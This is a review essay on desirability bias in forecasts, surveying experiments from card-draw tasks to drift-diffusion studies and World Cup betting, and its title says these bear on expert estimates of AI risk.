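# Desirability Bias in Probability Estimates: The Experimental Evidence and What It Implies for Expert Estimates of AI Risk

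## What a desirability bias is and what counts as evidence for it

Desirability bias is the effect of wanting an outcome on how likely a person thinks it is. Most people know it as wishful thinking, as when a shareholder expects a firm to win a contract because she owns its stock. The term also covers cases where not wanting an outcome makes it seem less likely. Psychologists have run experiments on the effect since the early 1950s, mostly with decks of cards and small sums of money, and have looked for signs of it among voters, sports fans and investment managers. It matters wherever people stand to gain or lose from the outcome they are forecasting. Experts who estimate the risks of artificial intelligence are often in that position, since some earn their living by building AI systems and others by warning about them.

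Krizan and Windschitl (2007) reviewed the experiments in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* and called the empirical basis for desirability bias "surprisingly thin", although most people take the bias for granted. They argued that much of the supposed evidence concerns something else, but they did not deny that people are often too hopeful.

### What the term leaves out

Overoptimism means expecting good outcomes more than the facts warrant, and desire is only one possible cause. A man may underestimate his risk of a disease because nobody told him what causes it. A roulette player who has bet on red may be too confident of winning because black has come up five times in a row and he thinks red is due. He would make the same mistake if he stood to lose on red. A desirability bias can also occur without overoptimism. If a gloomy person's wish for an outcome raises her estimate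 from 20 to 30 percent when the true chance is 50 percent, she shows a desirability bias but is still too pessimistic.

Control over the outcome can also confuse the evidence. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, which improves her chances, so she is right to raise her estimate. Researchers therefore test for the bias with outcomes that the forecaster cannot influence. Even then, people sometimes imagine they have control. Langer and Roth found in 1975 that participants were more hopeful about a coin toss when they threw the coin themselves. But overestimating one's control is a different error from thinking an outcome more likely just because one wants it.

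The term also excludes saying what one does not believe. A founder who tells investors that her company has a 90 percent chance of surviving, but privately puts it at 40 percent, is misreporting. She would have a desirability bias if she wanted success so much that she had come to believe the 90 percent, but investors would hear the same estimate either way. In 1954, the psychologist Julian Rotter raised a milder form of this worry about the early card experiments. He argued that a participant who loses nothing by being wrong may just announce the outcome she hopes for, since she has no need to keep her hopes and expectations apart. Later experimenters responded with accuracy incentives, which are instructions or payments that reward a correct forecast.

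### The 1932 election and the trouble with correlations

In 1936 the psychologist S. P. Hayes published figures on the 1932 US presidential election, in which Franklin Roosevelt beat Herbert Hoover. He reported that 93 percent of Roosevelt's supporters had expected Roosevelt to win, while 73 percent of Hoover's supporters had expected Hoover to win. Psychologists call this correlation between what people want and what they expect the preference–expectation link, and they have since found it among many other groups of voters and fans.

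Krizan and Windschitl point to two ways a gap like Hayes's could arise without wishful thinking. One is shared information. A voter whose newspaper praised Hoover and whose neighbours nearly all backed him had reasons both to like Hoover and to think he would win, so her preference need not have affected her forecast. The other is that some people come to prefer the candidate they expect to win, which political scientists call the bandwagon effect.

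A researcher could in principle measure what voters know and subtract its influence, but Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, explain why this is hard in practice. Controlling for how much each person knows isn't enough, because people who know equally much can know different things. If one voter has learned that a candidate is thoughtful and another that he is impetuous, they will reasonably differ in both how much they like him and how likely they think he is to win. Interviewing the same people several times can help show whether the preference or the expectation came first, but few researchers had done so by the time of the 2007 review.

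An experiment can address both alternative explanations. In an example from Krizan and Windschitl, two companies are competing for a contract. Every participant reads the same material about both, and the experimenter promises some of them, chosen at random, $1,000 if Company A wins. Because the choice is random, the groups do not differ on average in what they know or in what they expected beforehand, and nobody can have acquired the stake by expecting A to win. If the group with the stake then rates A's chances higher, the stake raised the rating. Krizan and Windschitl's review therefore included only studies in which the researchers themselves varied how desirable the outcome was. They searched published and unpublished work and found 17 reports that qualified.

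Even with random assignment, an experiment cannot isolate the effect of desirability if its manipulation also changes something else that affects belief. Ditto and colleagues (2003) had students test themselves for an invented enzyme condition. Some were told that their result was good for them and others that it was bad, and those who were told it was bad thought it less likely to be true. Wishful thinking could explain this, but a student who has always been healthy also has grounds to doubt bad medical news whether or not it upsets her. The manipulation had changed how surprising the result was as well as how welcome it was. Offering a cash prize avoids this problem because the prize carries no information about the event, but a few dollars may stir much weaker desires than health, pride or fear do.

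### Surveys of optimism about one's own life

The common belief that people are optimists by nature rests mostly on surveys in which they compare themselves with others. Neil Weinstein began this line of work with *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), in which 258 college students compared their own chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they rated their own chances as higher than their classmates' for good events and lower for bad ones. In the format that later became usual, participants circle a number from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). Individual risks in a population must average out to the average risk, so a mean answer below zero for heart disease seems to prove that the group is too optimistic.

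Most people can have a below-average risk. Suppose 80 out of 100 people have a 1 percent risk of some disease and the other 20 have a 21 percent risk. The average risk is 5 percent (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21), so the 80 would be right to say that theirs is below average. *Optimistic bias and food*, a review of research on how people see dietary risks, is therefore wrong to make a cruder form of the argument, that it is unrealistic for most people to think their risk is lower than other people's.

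The mean answer is a better measure in theory, since 80 people at 4 points below the average exactly balance 20 people at 16 points above it. But the short scale can distort the mean. If the 80 circle −1 and the 20 circle +3, the highest option, the mean is −0.2, and a researcher would record optimism in a group where nobody has made a mistake. The 20 would have to circle +4 to bring the mean to zero.

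Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, a title borrowed from Weinstein, generalized these observations into a critique: unbiased answers can produce the patterns that researchers had taken for optimism. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, restate the critique using lung cancer, which about 6 percent of people in the UK contract. They imagine participants who know their own future perfectly. The 6 percent who will fall ill circle +3, the other 94 percent circle −1, and the mean is −0.76. They call this distortion scale attenuation. A similar effect appears in real data, where one earlier study found a larger optimism effect on a scale from −4 to +4 than on one from −100 to +100.

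Small samples add to the problem, because they tend to contain too few of the minority who will experience the bad event. A random sample of 25 people should include 1.5 future lung cancer patients on average, but about 55 percent of such samples will include one or none. Unlike scale attenuation, this shortfall cancels out over many samples, so it makes a typical single study appear to show optimism without shifting the average of all possible studies.

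Harris and colleagues also describe a subtler effect, base rate regression. People's guesses about rare events contain errors, and since a guess cannot fall below zero, the errors push the average guess upward. Suppose a disease strikes 5 percent of people, but everyone believes it strikes 10 percent. Each person also has some evidence about their own risk, such as family history, which points to the disease in 80 percent of those who will get it and 20 percent of those who won't. This means 23 percent of people have worrying evidence. If everyone starts from the mistaken 10 percent and applies Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability given new evidence), people with worrying evidence should put their own risk at about 31 percent, and everyone else should put theirs at about 3 percent. The average of these personal estimates is 9.2 percent. The group therefore overestimates its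 own risk, which is really 5 percent, yet looks optimistic because it puts the average person's risk at 10 percent.

Rare good events can distinguish the critique's explanation from real optimism. Most people will not experience them, so by the same arithmetic the mean answer should fall below zero, which looks like pessimism when the event is good. Optimists should instead rate their chances above average. Weinstein's good events included fairly common ones, such as owning a home and living past eighty, so his survey was poorly suited to separating the two explanations. When Harris and colleagues asked about a wider range of events, the answers fit the critique. According to the table in the published *Correction* (2017), participants rated their chances well above average (+1.28) for owning a home, which they thought happened to about 72 percent of people, and below average (−0.45) for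 living past 90, which they thought happened to about 23 percent. Across five studies that controlled for the statistical artefacts, the team found no remaining optimism.

That pattern does not prove that people reason without error. Kruger and Burrus (2004), in *Egocentrism and focalism in unrealistic optimism (and pessimism)*, also found it, and they explained that people think hard about their own chances and too little about the average person's. As a result, people judge an event that is rare for everyone to be especially unlikely for themselves. This error does not depend on desire, since it makes people pessimistic about rare good events and optimistic about rare bad ones.

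The dispute is unresolved. James Shepperd and colleagues replied in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013) that the criticisms apply mainly to findings in which a whole group compares itself with the average, and that they weaken even those findings less than they seem to. Even if Shepperd's side is right and the optimism is real, the surveys don't show a desirability bias, because the researchers did not assign participants different outcomes to want. Everyone wants to avoid cancer, so there is no comparison group that wants it or doesn't care. People also have some control over many of the events, which gives them legitimate reasons to think their own chances differ from the average.

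### How researchers measure an expectation

The kind of answer an experiment on the bias collects matters a great deal. An outcome prediction names what will happen, such as "Team A will win." A likelihood judgment expresses how likely the outcome is, in words, on a rating scale or as a number. A likelihood judgment given as a number from 0 to 100 percent is a stated probability, such as "Team A has a 60 percent chance." A person whose belief moves from 49 to 51 percent may well reverse her prediction, while her stated probability rises by only two points.

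Researchers usually summarise predictions with an odds ratio (OR), which is the odds of a response in one condition divided by the odds in another, so that 1 means no difference. If 60 percent of people with money on Team A predict that A will win, and 40 percent of people with money on Team B also predict that A will win, the odds are 1.5 and 0.67 and the odds ratio is 2.25. For likelihood judgments they report Hedges' g, the difference between two group means in units of their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If one group averages 55 percent, the other 50, and the standard deviation is 25 points, g is 0.2. By convention 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, and Krizan and Windschitl give 1.4, 2.5 and 4.3 as the rough equivalents in odds ratios. For games of chance, their pooled figures were an odds ratio of 2.26 for predictions and a g of 0.01 for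 likelihood judgments.

The kind of uncertainty may matter too. *Epistemic versus Aleatory Judgment Under Uncertainty* contrasts a bingo player who is one number short of winning with a juror who has heard evidence on both sides of a criminal case. The player faces aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the event itself and which no amount of study can reduce. The juror faces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing something knowable, in this case whether the defendant did it. Most forecasts that people care about involve both kinds. Yet *The desirability bias in predictions under aleatory and epistemic uncertainty* (2022) notes that experiments with purely aleatory uncertainty dominated the research for decades. It is not obvious that findings about card draws carry over to questions where there is evidence to interpret.

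### Why forecasts may resist desire

Psychologists have good evidence that motives influence many other judgments. People who fail a test think worse of the test, and people find research less convincing when it implies bad news for themselves. This is called motivated reasoning, and desirability bias is the special case that concerns expectations about the future. Krizan and Windschitl doubt that what holds for motivated reasoning in general also holds for desirability bias, because a forecast can be checked. Someone who forecasts that a certain card will come up knows she will find out within seconds whether she was right, whereas no later event will show that a person was wrong to call a test unfair. Their argument builds on Ziva Kunda's point that people reach the conclusion they want only as far as they can construct a reasonable justification for it.

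Krizan and Windschitl's 2009 article lists other restraints besides embarrassment, including the wish to avoid disappointment, which leads people to lower their hopes in advance, and the superstition that voicing confidence will jinx the result. These pressures can push a forecast below what it would have been if the person had no stake in the outcome, so when an experiment finds no average effect, two opposite effects may have cancelled out.

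These are reasons to expect a weaker bias in forecasts, but only experiments can show whether it is weaker. The argument also depends on the forecaster believing that the forecast will be checked. Gilovich and colleagues found in 1993 that people became less overoptimistic about their own performance on a task as the time to perform it approached. The bias is therefore probably weaker in a forecast that will be checked in an hour than in one that will be checked in thirty years, when the forecaster may have retired and few people will remember what she said.

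## Experiments that ask people which outcome will happen

The most direct way to look for a desirability bias is to give people a stake in an outcome and then ask them whether it will happen. Psychologists have mostly done this with the marked-card task. The experimenter tells a participant how many cards in a deck are marked, say four out of ten, and whether a marked card will win or lose her a dollar. The participant predicts whether the next card will be marked. Someone then draws a card, and if it is marked, the participant wins or loses the dollar regardless of her prediction. She repeats this with other decks, usually without learning any results until the end. Because the decks with gains and the decks with losses have the same proportions of marked cards, a difference between the two sets of predictions should come from the money.

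A participant who cared only about being right would ignore the dollar and always predict the more common kind of card. If four of the ten cards were marked, she would predict an unmarked one.

### The first card experiments

R. W. Marks first used this task in 1951, with children. As Krizan and Windschitl describe the study, each child saw five pairs of packs of cards. Both packs in a pair had the same proportion of picture cards, which was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent. Drawing a picture card won the child a point with one pack and lost the child a point with the other. Before every draw, Marks asked whether the child expected a picture, and stressed that the question was about "what you really believe will happen". At every proportion, considerably more children expected a picture when it would win them a point than when it would lose them one. When only 10 percent of the cards were pictures,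 almost half the children expected to draw one if it won a point, and none did if it lost a point.

F. W. Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953 and found a much smaller effect. Averaged over all the proportions, 61 percent of the students expected a marked card when it won points and 48 percent when it lost points. The odds ratio was about 1.7 (61/39 divided by 48/52), compared with 15.9 for Marks's children. Krizan and Windschitl left Marks's result out of their pooled estimate because it was far from all the others and because no other study had used children. In the adult studies they pooled, the odds ratio ranged from 1.3 to 3.7.

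Neither Marks nor Irwin rewarded correct predictions, so both studies were open to Rotter's objection that participants might only be stating their wishes. In response, Crandall, Solomon and Kellaway stressed accuracy to their participants in 1955. The money tied to the draw still swayed predictions, but only for decks with exactly half the cards marked. In 1995 David Budescu and Maryellen Bruderman also offered small payments for accuracy. They found the bias at other proportions too, though it was again strongest for evenly split decks. Across the card and light-flash studies that Krizan and Windschitl pooled, the bias was about as large with accuracy incentives as without them.

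This answers Rotter only in part, because the incentives were weak where the bias was strongest. When half the cards are marked, every prediction is equally likely to be right, so a participant loses nothing by predicting the card she wants. With an uneven deck she loses very little. If a correct prediction pays 25 cents and four cards out of ten are marked, predicting an unmarked card earns 15 cents on average and predicting a marked one earns 10, a difference of five cents. The payments show that some people will forgo a few cents to predict what they want, but those people may not have believed their predictions.

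Budescu and Bruderman were also interested in the illusion of control, which Langer and Roth had studied with coin tosses. The children in Marks's study drew the cards themselves, so a child might have expected a winning card because she thought she had a lucky hand. Budescu and Bruderman found the desirability bias in all three of their experiments, with odds ratios of 3.6, 2.0 and 1.8. Later researchers also found it when the experimenter drew the card, so the bias does not require participants to draw the cards themselves.

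### The biased-guessing account

By 2010 researchers had run twelve experiments in which people made yes-or-no predictions in the marked-card task or a close variant. All twelve had produced a significant bias, but few of the researchers had tried to explain it in detail. In *The desirability bias in predictions* (2010), Windschitl, Smith and colleagues set out four possible explanations and ran five experiments to choose between them.

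One possible explanation was that the experimenters had caused the effect. In the older studies, the person who asked "Will it be a marked card?" knew what the card was worth, and may have asked in a more encouraging tone when it was worth something. Another was biased evaluation, in which "four out of ten" looks like a better chance to someone who wants a marked card. A third was a biased threshold, in which the participant sees the same 40 percent chance whether or not she wants a marked card, but will say yes at a lower probability if she wants one.

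Windschitl and colleagues favoured a fourth explanation, which they called biased guessing. They proposed that people assess the evidence realistically but lean towards the answer they want when the answer feels like a guess. If five of ten cards are marked, a participant has to guess. If four are marked, she can still predict a marked card without contradicting anything she knows, by reasoning that a marked card comes up four times in ten and this is one of those times. Other experiments had already shown that people sometimes predict the less likely of two outcomes, even though they would be right more often if they always predicted the more likely one.

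To rule out the experimenter's influence, the team had a computer show the stakes and record the predictions where the experimenter could not see them. Fifteen students each made predictions about 30 decks of ten cards and earned 25 cents for each correct prediction. Each deck had its own two markings, such as blue and orange, and the researchers secretly designated one as critical. Drawing a critical card won the student a dollar, lost her a dollar or made no difference, while drawing the other kind never affected her money. The percentages below show how often the students predicted the critical card.

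| Critical cards out of 10 | Card gains $1 | Card worth nothing | Card loses $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 47 | 3 | 17 |
| 5 | 90 | 60 | 23 |
| 6 | 93 | 90 | 70 |
| 7 | 100 | 97 | 80 |
| All decks | 69 | 50 | 38 |

Each figure for a single kind of deck comes from only 30 predictions, so small differences mean little. But the bias was clearly largest for the even decks, where students predicted the critical card 67 percentage points more often when it gained them a dollar than when it lost them one. Across all decks, twelve of the fifteen students predicted the critical card more often when it gained them money, and the other three showed no difference. The experimenter did not know the stakes, so her tone of voice could not have produced the result.

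### Trivia questions

The team then replaced the cards with trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. A participant might learn that she would gain a dollar if the whale was the right answer, whichever answer she gave, and another 25 cents if she answered correctly. Windschitl and colleagues expected the bias to shrink, because a participant who thinks that lions are probably louder cannot answer "whale" as a mere guess without contradicting her own opinion. If desire instead makes evidence look stronger, the bias should be at least as large as with cards, because half-remembered facts leave more room for interpretation than a count of cards. A lower threshold for welcome answers should also work the same way for trivia as for cards.

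Participants who answered trivia questions chose an answer 57.9 percent of the time when it would gain them a dollar and 52.3 percent of the time when it would lose them one. This 5.6-point gap was not statistically significant, and it was much smaller than the 26-point gap in a parallel group that predicted cards. The researchers had seen no effect in the first trivia participants, so they enlarged that group to 39 to make sure they weren't missing one.

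The next experiment used 18 of the earlier trivia questions and 12 new ones that were nearly impossible, such as whether Andrew Jenkins or Edward Walker invented the lava lamp. When the 30 participants later gave probabilities for the answers to the new questions, 71 percent of their estimates were 50 percent, so most of these answers were guesses. On the new questions, participants chose an answer 48.3 percent of the time when it would gain them a dollar and 30.8 percent of the time when it would lose them one, a statistically significant difference. On the old questions the difference was smaller, 61.7 against 52.8 percent, and not significant.

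This is weaker support for biased guessing than it first appears. The gap was 17.5 points on the impossible questions and 8.9 points on the ordinary ones, but the difference between the two gaps was not significant. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the bias disappears when people know something about the subject. The bias could just be smaller, and too small to detect reliably with a few dozen participants.

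Trivia questions also differ from card draws in that the answer is already fixed when the participant responds. To test whether this mattered, Windschitl and colleagues repeated the card task but drew each card before asking participants which one it was. Participants named the critical card 72.3 percent of the time when it would win them a dollar and 37.7 percent when it would lose them one. The bias was as large as before, so fixing the outcome in advance does not prevent it when people still have to guess.

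### Asking for a hunch

The most direct test of the account invited people to guess. For each deck, 44 students used one slider to give their "statistical assessment" of which card would come up and another to give their "hunch or intuition". The researchers told them that the two answers could differ but did not suggest in which direction. When half the cards were critical, the assessments averaged 50 percent whatever the card was worth. The hunches averaged 61 percent when the card would gain a dollar, 51 percent when it was worth nothing and 53 percent when it would lose a dollar. The same students could report the odds correctly while their hunches favoured the card they wanted.

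Windschitl and colleagues noted that the bias was smaller in hunches than in predictions. It also came entirely from the cards that would gain participants a dollar, since hunches about losing cards were no lower than hunches about cards worth nothing. The format also encouraged participants to separate the two answers, because someone who has just stated the odds and then sees a second slider for her hunch may think the researchers want a different answer. That would explain why hunches differed from the stated odds, but not why they shifted towards the outcomes people wanted.

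The team also gave participants personality and ability tests, but the scores barely predicted who would show the bias. People who were optimistic in general were no more biased than pessimists. People who were better with numbers were somewhat less biased in the card experiments (r = −0.29), but this was one of only two significant results among 30 correlations, and chance alone would produce one or two.

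### Car races and robots

The outcome of a card draw is uncertain only because of chance (aleatory uncertainty), while the answer to a trivia question is uncertain only because people lack knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Windschitl and colleagues thought this difference explained the contrast between their results, because chance lets people treat an unlikely prediction as a reasonable guess. *The desirability bias in predictions under aleatory and epistemic uncertainty*, by Windschitl and a new team, reports six studies that tested this idea. People had to judge the events for themselves, and the researchers could vary the amount of chance involved.

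In the first study, 53 students predicted the results of races between toy cars. Each student picked one of two teams, blue or yellow, while the cars were covered, and gained points towards a snack whenever a car from that team won. Before each race the student handled both cars. In some pairs the two looked equally fast, while in others one was visibly battered or flimsy. Every pair raced twice, once on smooth, narrow tracks and once on an obstacle course, a board with posts, rough strips and lumps of dried caulk. The obstacles made the races less predictable. The car that looked slower won 18 percent of the time on the obstacle course and 4 percent on the smooth tracks.

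When the two cars looked equally fast, students predicted a yellow win 75 percent of the time if they were on the yellow team and 43 percent if they were on the blue team. When one car looked faster, the gap shrank to 8 points or less. This fits the idea that people follow their wishes when the evidence favors neither outcome. Chance did not have the expected effect. Averaged over all pairs, the bias was about 16 points on the obstacle course and 12 on the smooth tracks, not a significant difference.

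The researchers wondered whether the obstacles had made students pessimistic. Students may have pictured their own car hitting a post and forgotten that the other car might hit one too, and this pessimism could have offset the extra freedom to guess. In one follow-up, the researchers added so many obstacles that the slower car won a third of the uneven races. In another, they hung a sign over the course that read either "Opportunity Parkway", with a rainbow and a pot of gold, or "Hazard Parkway", with a skull and crossbones. Neither change significantly changed the bias.

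The last two studies, with 256 online participants, replaced the cars with two virtual robots. Each robot fetched a grid of 400 coloured squares, and participants saw both grids for four seconds before predicting which had more squares of a certain colour. Participants whose robot lost had to find a spelling mistake before continuing. For half the participants, the computer counted the whole grid, so anyone with time to count the squares would have known the winner. For the other half, it counted one randomly chosen eighth of each grid, which added chance. The bias was about 13 points when the computer counted the whole grid and 20 points when it counted an eighth.

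Chance therefore increased the bias in the robot game but not in the car races. When the researchers combined all their results, chance had no significant effect, but evenly balanced evidence still had one. The bias also appeared in the whole-grid condition, where chance played no part because participants could see both grids. The questions there were far from impossible, and participants usually judged the clearer pairs correctly. The trivia experiments had suggested that the bias occurred in a much narrower range of cases.

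The car races were less tightly controlled than the card experiments because the experimenters knew which team each student was on and paid nothing extra for correct predictions. But the robot game, which had no experimenter in the room who could give hints, also produced a clear bias.

### The account of Lench and colleagues

Heather Lench and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2014. According to the summary in *The desirability bias in predictions under aleatory and epistemic uncertainty*, they proposed that wanting an outcome makes its probability seem more variable. A person who hears that her chance of winning is 30 percent treats the figure as less definite if she wants to win, which gives her room to predict a win. In one experiment, they told some participants that the chance of drawing a particular card was between 10 and 50 percent and told others that it was between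 20 and 40 percent. The midpoint of both ranges is 30 percent, but the participants who heard the wider range showed more bias.

Under biased guessing, a person's wishes affect only her prediction, not her view of the odds. Lench and colleagues instead propose that her wishes change how she sees the odds before she answers. The experiment with ranges can't distinguish these accounts, because the wider range reaches 50 percent, where a prediction is a pure guess. A participant who saw the odds realistically could use that possibility to justify predicting the outcome she wanted. The car races also provide little support for Lench's account. If room for variation lets people predict what they want, the obstacle course should have increased the bias, although Windschitl's team did not design the races to test this explanation.

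### Separating the explanations with response times

Counting predictions cannot show whether desire changes how people see the evidence or only what they say about it. So some researchers have also measured how long people take to answer and fitted a drift-diffusion model to the results. Psychologists commonly use this model to study choices between two options.

The model treats a decision as a running total of evidence that moves between two boundaries, one for each answer. Its starting point is normally halfway between them. Evidence moves the total towards one boundary at an average speed called the drift rate, while random noise makes it fluctuate. The person answers when the total reaches a boundary. A cautious person has boundaries further apart, so she takes longer and makes fewer mistakes. Researchers look for the starting point, drift rate and distance between boundaries that best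 reproduce both people's answers and the time they took.

Desire could shift the starting point toward the desired answer. Only the distances from the starting point to the boundaries matter in the model, so this shift is equivalent to requiring less evidence for the desired answer and more for the other, which is how a biased threshold would appear.

Desire could instead affect the drift, as it would if people evaluated evidence in a biased way. For example, a person might count each piece of welcome evidence as 1.1 and each piece of unwelcome evidence as 0.9. Every piece then leaves the total 0.1 closer to the desired answer than it should be, so the total drifts that way even when the evidence is balanced.

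Caution reduces the effect of a head start but increases the effect of a biased drift, so the two biases can produce identical predictions in one situation and different ones in another. Suppose the evidence is perfectly balanced, the boundaries are 2 units apart, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 unit after one second. A head start of 0.1 units then leads to the desired answer 55 percent of the time, and so does a drift of 0.1 units per second. If the person becomes more cautious and the boundaries move to 4 units apart, the same head start covers a smaller part of the distance and leads to the desired answer 52.5 percent of the time. The drift has longer to act, so it leads to the desired answer 60 percent of the time.

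The model also shows why the card and car results could not settle the question. When the boundaries are again 2 units apart and the evidence is strong enough for an unbiased person to be right 88 percent of the time, the head start and the biased drift each change the predictions by only 2 or 3 points, compared with 5 when the evidence was balanced. Researchers would therefore see more bias for evenly matched cars whether desire affected the starting point, the drift or both.

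### The factory game

Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, applied the model to a game in which 84 participants watched telephones and televisions pass along a conveyor belt. Participants had to say whether they were visiting a factory that made mostly telephones or one that made mostly televisions. They could watch for as long as they liked, and they gained points for correct answers and lost points for wrong ones. Each participant had also "invested" in one kind of factory. They received a bonus when visiting that kind and a penalty when visiting the other, whatever they answered. The researchers checked that participants understood this.

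Participants said 53.7 percent of the time that they were in the factory they had invested in, which was more often than they actually were. They mistook an unwelcome factory for a welcome one in 31 percent of cases and made the opposite mistake in 25 percent. They also watched fewer items before giving the answer they wanted than before giving the unwelcome one, and needed a smaller share of those items to support it.

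Gesiarz and colleagues compared six versions of the model. The version that best fitted the data had a bias in both the starting point and the drift, and the same was true when they repeated the study with 92 other people. The head start was small, with an average starting point of 0.512 on a scale where 0.5 is halfway between the boundaries. That would produce the desired answer 51.2 percent of the time if the evidence were balanced and the drift unbiased. The bias in the drift appeared in 87 percent of participants, compared with 62 percent for the head start. Gesiarz and colleagues point out that a head start alone would mostly cause hasty mistakes that people could correct by watching longer. Watching longer may not correct the mistakes if people also give more weight to welcome evidence.

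The effects in the factory game and the trivia experiments are similar in size, although the results seem to contradict each other, since the kind of factory was a matter of fact and participants could gather as much evidence as they wanted. Participants in the factory game were about 6 or 7 points more likely to give an answer when they wanted it to be true than when they wanted the opposite. The gap in the first trivia experiment was 5.6 points, which Windschitl and colleagues could not distinguish from zero with 39 participants. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the trivia participants may have had a bias too small for the experiment to detect.

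### Diffusion models applied to predictions

*The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions* (Strueder, Park and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of model to study predictions about future events, whereas participants in the factory game judged a present fact. The researchers showed 147 participants grids of squares in two colours and asked which colour a randomly selected square would be. They varied how much of the grid each colour filled and made some colours more desirable than others. As in the factory game, participants needed less evidence to predict the colour they wanted, and they also more readily took the evidence to support it.

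Windschitl, who worked on this study, had claimed with his colleagues in 2010 that people assess the evidence realistically, which is hard to reconcile with the second effect. The form of the evidence may explain the difference. A participant who reads that four out of ten cards are marked has very little left to assess, so her wishes can affect little besides her guess. Someone who looks at a patchwork of colours has to estimate the proportions herself, and her wishes can affect that estimate.

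In the model, a biased drift is a steady pull towards one answer. That pull could come from giving extra weight to welcome evidence, or from a constant inclination towards the hopeful answer regardless of the evidence, so a biased drift does not prove that people see the evidence differently. The explanation of Lench and colleagues is even harder to test this way, because a probability that seems more variable does not by itself pull a person in either direction.

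### Letting people search for evidence

Outside the laboratory, people usually choose what evidence to look at, and their desires could also affect their predictions through that choice. *Optimistic Predictions Under Uncertainty*, a preprint by Strueder, Looi and colleagues (2026), describes three studies in which participants again predicted the colour of a randomly selected square. Some participants saw the whole grid at once, while others had to uncover it. Those who had to uncover it preferred to look for evidence associated with the outcome they wanted, and they adjusted how much they gathered according to what they saw early on.

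The participants who searched for evidence were no more biased overall than those who saw everything at once. Kunda argued that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, so one would expect more bias from those who searched, because choosing the evidence should make justification easier. Strueder and colleagues attributed the lack of a difference to an opposite tendency for participants who searched more to make less biased predictions.

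Participants decided for themselves when to stop searching, so we can't conclude that making people search longer would reduce the bias. If someone who uncovers a few welcome squares stops at once and predicts what she wants, short searches will be associated with hopeful predictions even if searching longer doesn't reduce the bias. Strueder and colleagues' follow-up studies suggest that such selective stopping could contribute to the pattern, along with people's need to justify the effort they have put in.

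The result is also in some tension with the warning from Gesiarz and colleagues that a biased drift could increase the influence of desire as evidence accumulates. Both groups of researchers agree that desire affects more than a final guess, but they have not established whether more evidence strengthens or weakens its influence. These experiments also don't show how much desire changes the probabilities people would state. If desire alters how people take in the evidence, their stated probabilities should shift too, but if it only affects their guesses, those probabilities might barely change.

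## Controlled experiments that ask for a probability

*The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (Bar-Hillel and Budescu, 1995) reports seven experiments in which people stated probabilities instead of predicting an outcome. The experiments found slight evidence of a bias in one situation and none in the others.

### Grids, beads and custody battles

In the first four experiments, participants looked at a grid of squares or a jar of beads, with two colours in each. They estimated the probability of randomly drawing a colour that would either win or lose them money. The researchers also offered an award to the most accurate participant. Participants did not give higher probabilities to the colours that would win them money, as they might have if wanting a colour had made them see more of it. In two of the experiments, they gave somewhat lower ones.

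The fifth and sixth experiments left more to interpretation. Participants read short stories about two contestants, such as parents fighting for custody of a child or firms bidding for a contract. Some judged how likely one contestant was to win, while others judged how desirable that would be. The researchers added details that made a contestant more appealing without affecting its chances. For example, they asked participants to imagine owning stock in one of the firms. These details did not make participants think the contestant was more likely to win.

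As Krizan and Windschitl point out, participants had little reason to care who won an imaginary contract. Bar-Hillel and Budescu gave participants a reason by promising them a ticket in a $75 lottery if a particular contestant won. These participants rated that contestant's chances slightly higher than did those who were promised a ticket if the rival won.

In the last experiment, participants estimated the probability that the Dow Jones index of US share prices would change by 20 points or more in a given week. Some would get a lottery ticket if it did, and others if it didn't. Those who wanted a large change did not think it more likely than the others did. But the researchers had also promised $20 to the participant whose estimate came closest to an expert's, and participants' comments suggested that this may have suppressed a bias. Their own hopes wouldn't help them guess what an expert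 would say.

Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that desire can affect which evidence comes to mind, but not how likely people judge an outcome to be from the evidence they are considering. An earlier version of *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (Bar-Hillel and Budescu, 1993) argued only that people can have hopeful thoughts without evaluating the evidence differently.

The grid and jar results fit the published conclusion, since participants had all the evidence in front of them. The Dow Jones and story results fit it less well. Participants had to supply their own evidence about the Dow Jones, so desire should have influenced their estimates considerably, but it had no effect. The stories supplied the evidence, but the lottery ticket still had a small effect. The $20 reward could explain the Dow Jones result, and participants' existing beliefs about courts or companies could explain the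 story result. Even so, these experiments don't establish that desire works through memory alone.

### The World Cup studies

Bar-Hillel and Budescu looked for the bias again with Moty Amar, using the football World Cups of 2002 and 2006. They chose football because its fans are notorious for wishful thinking. Participants estimated various teams' chances of winning their next games. The researchers picked a team at random and promised participants money if it won. These participants gave the team a better chance of winning than those who would earn money if its opponent won. This looked like the desirability bias that the earlier experiments had failed to find.

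The researchers then ran a follow-up study in which they offered no money for any team's victory and told participants only that one team was "of special interest". Participants again gave that team a better chance of winning than did those who were told the same about its opponent, and the effect was about as large as the effect of the money. In their 2008 article, the three researchers argued that the simplest explanation for both results was salience, meaning that the money and the phrase had each made one team stand out, and people had judged that team more likely to win because it stood out.

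Salience may have this effect because of what psychologists call focalism. When people judge how likely one competitor is to beat another, they tend to think about the strengths and weaknesses of the one they were asked about and neglect the other's. A team that has qualified for the World Cup has many strengths, so a person who thinks mostly about that team may overrate its chances even if she doesn't care who wins.

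But the equal effects would show that desire adds nothing only if the money and the phrase drew the same amount of attention to the team. For example, the phrase might have raised estimates by six points through attention alone, while the money raised them by three points through attention and three through desire. The phrase could also have raised estimates by hinting that the team was good, since it told participants that researchers found the team especially interesting.

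Sampling error makes the comparison even less certain. If each effect were six points with a standard error of two, the difference between them would be zero with a standard error of about 2.8. Desire could then have contributed as much as five points without the researchers detecting it.

Attention may also be how desire affects expectations. People who will earn money if Brazil wins may enjoy imagining a Brazilian victory, and Krizan and Windschitl cite research showing that imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. That would be a real desirability bias. The result would be mistaken for desirability bias only if the team stood out because the experimenter had named it, whether or not participants wanted it to win.

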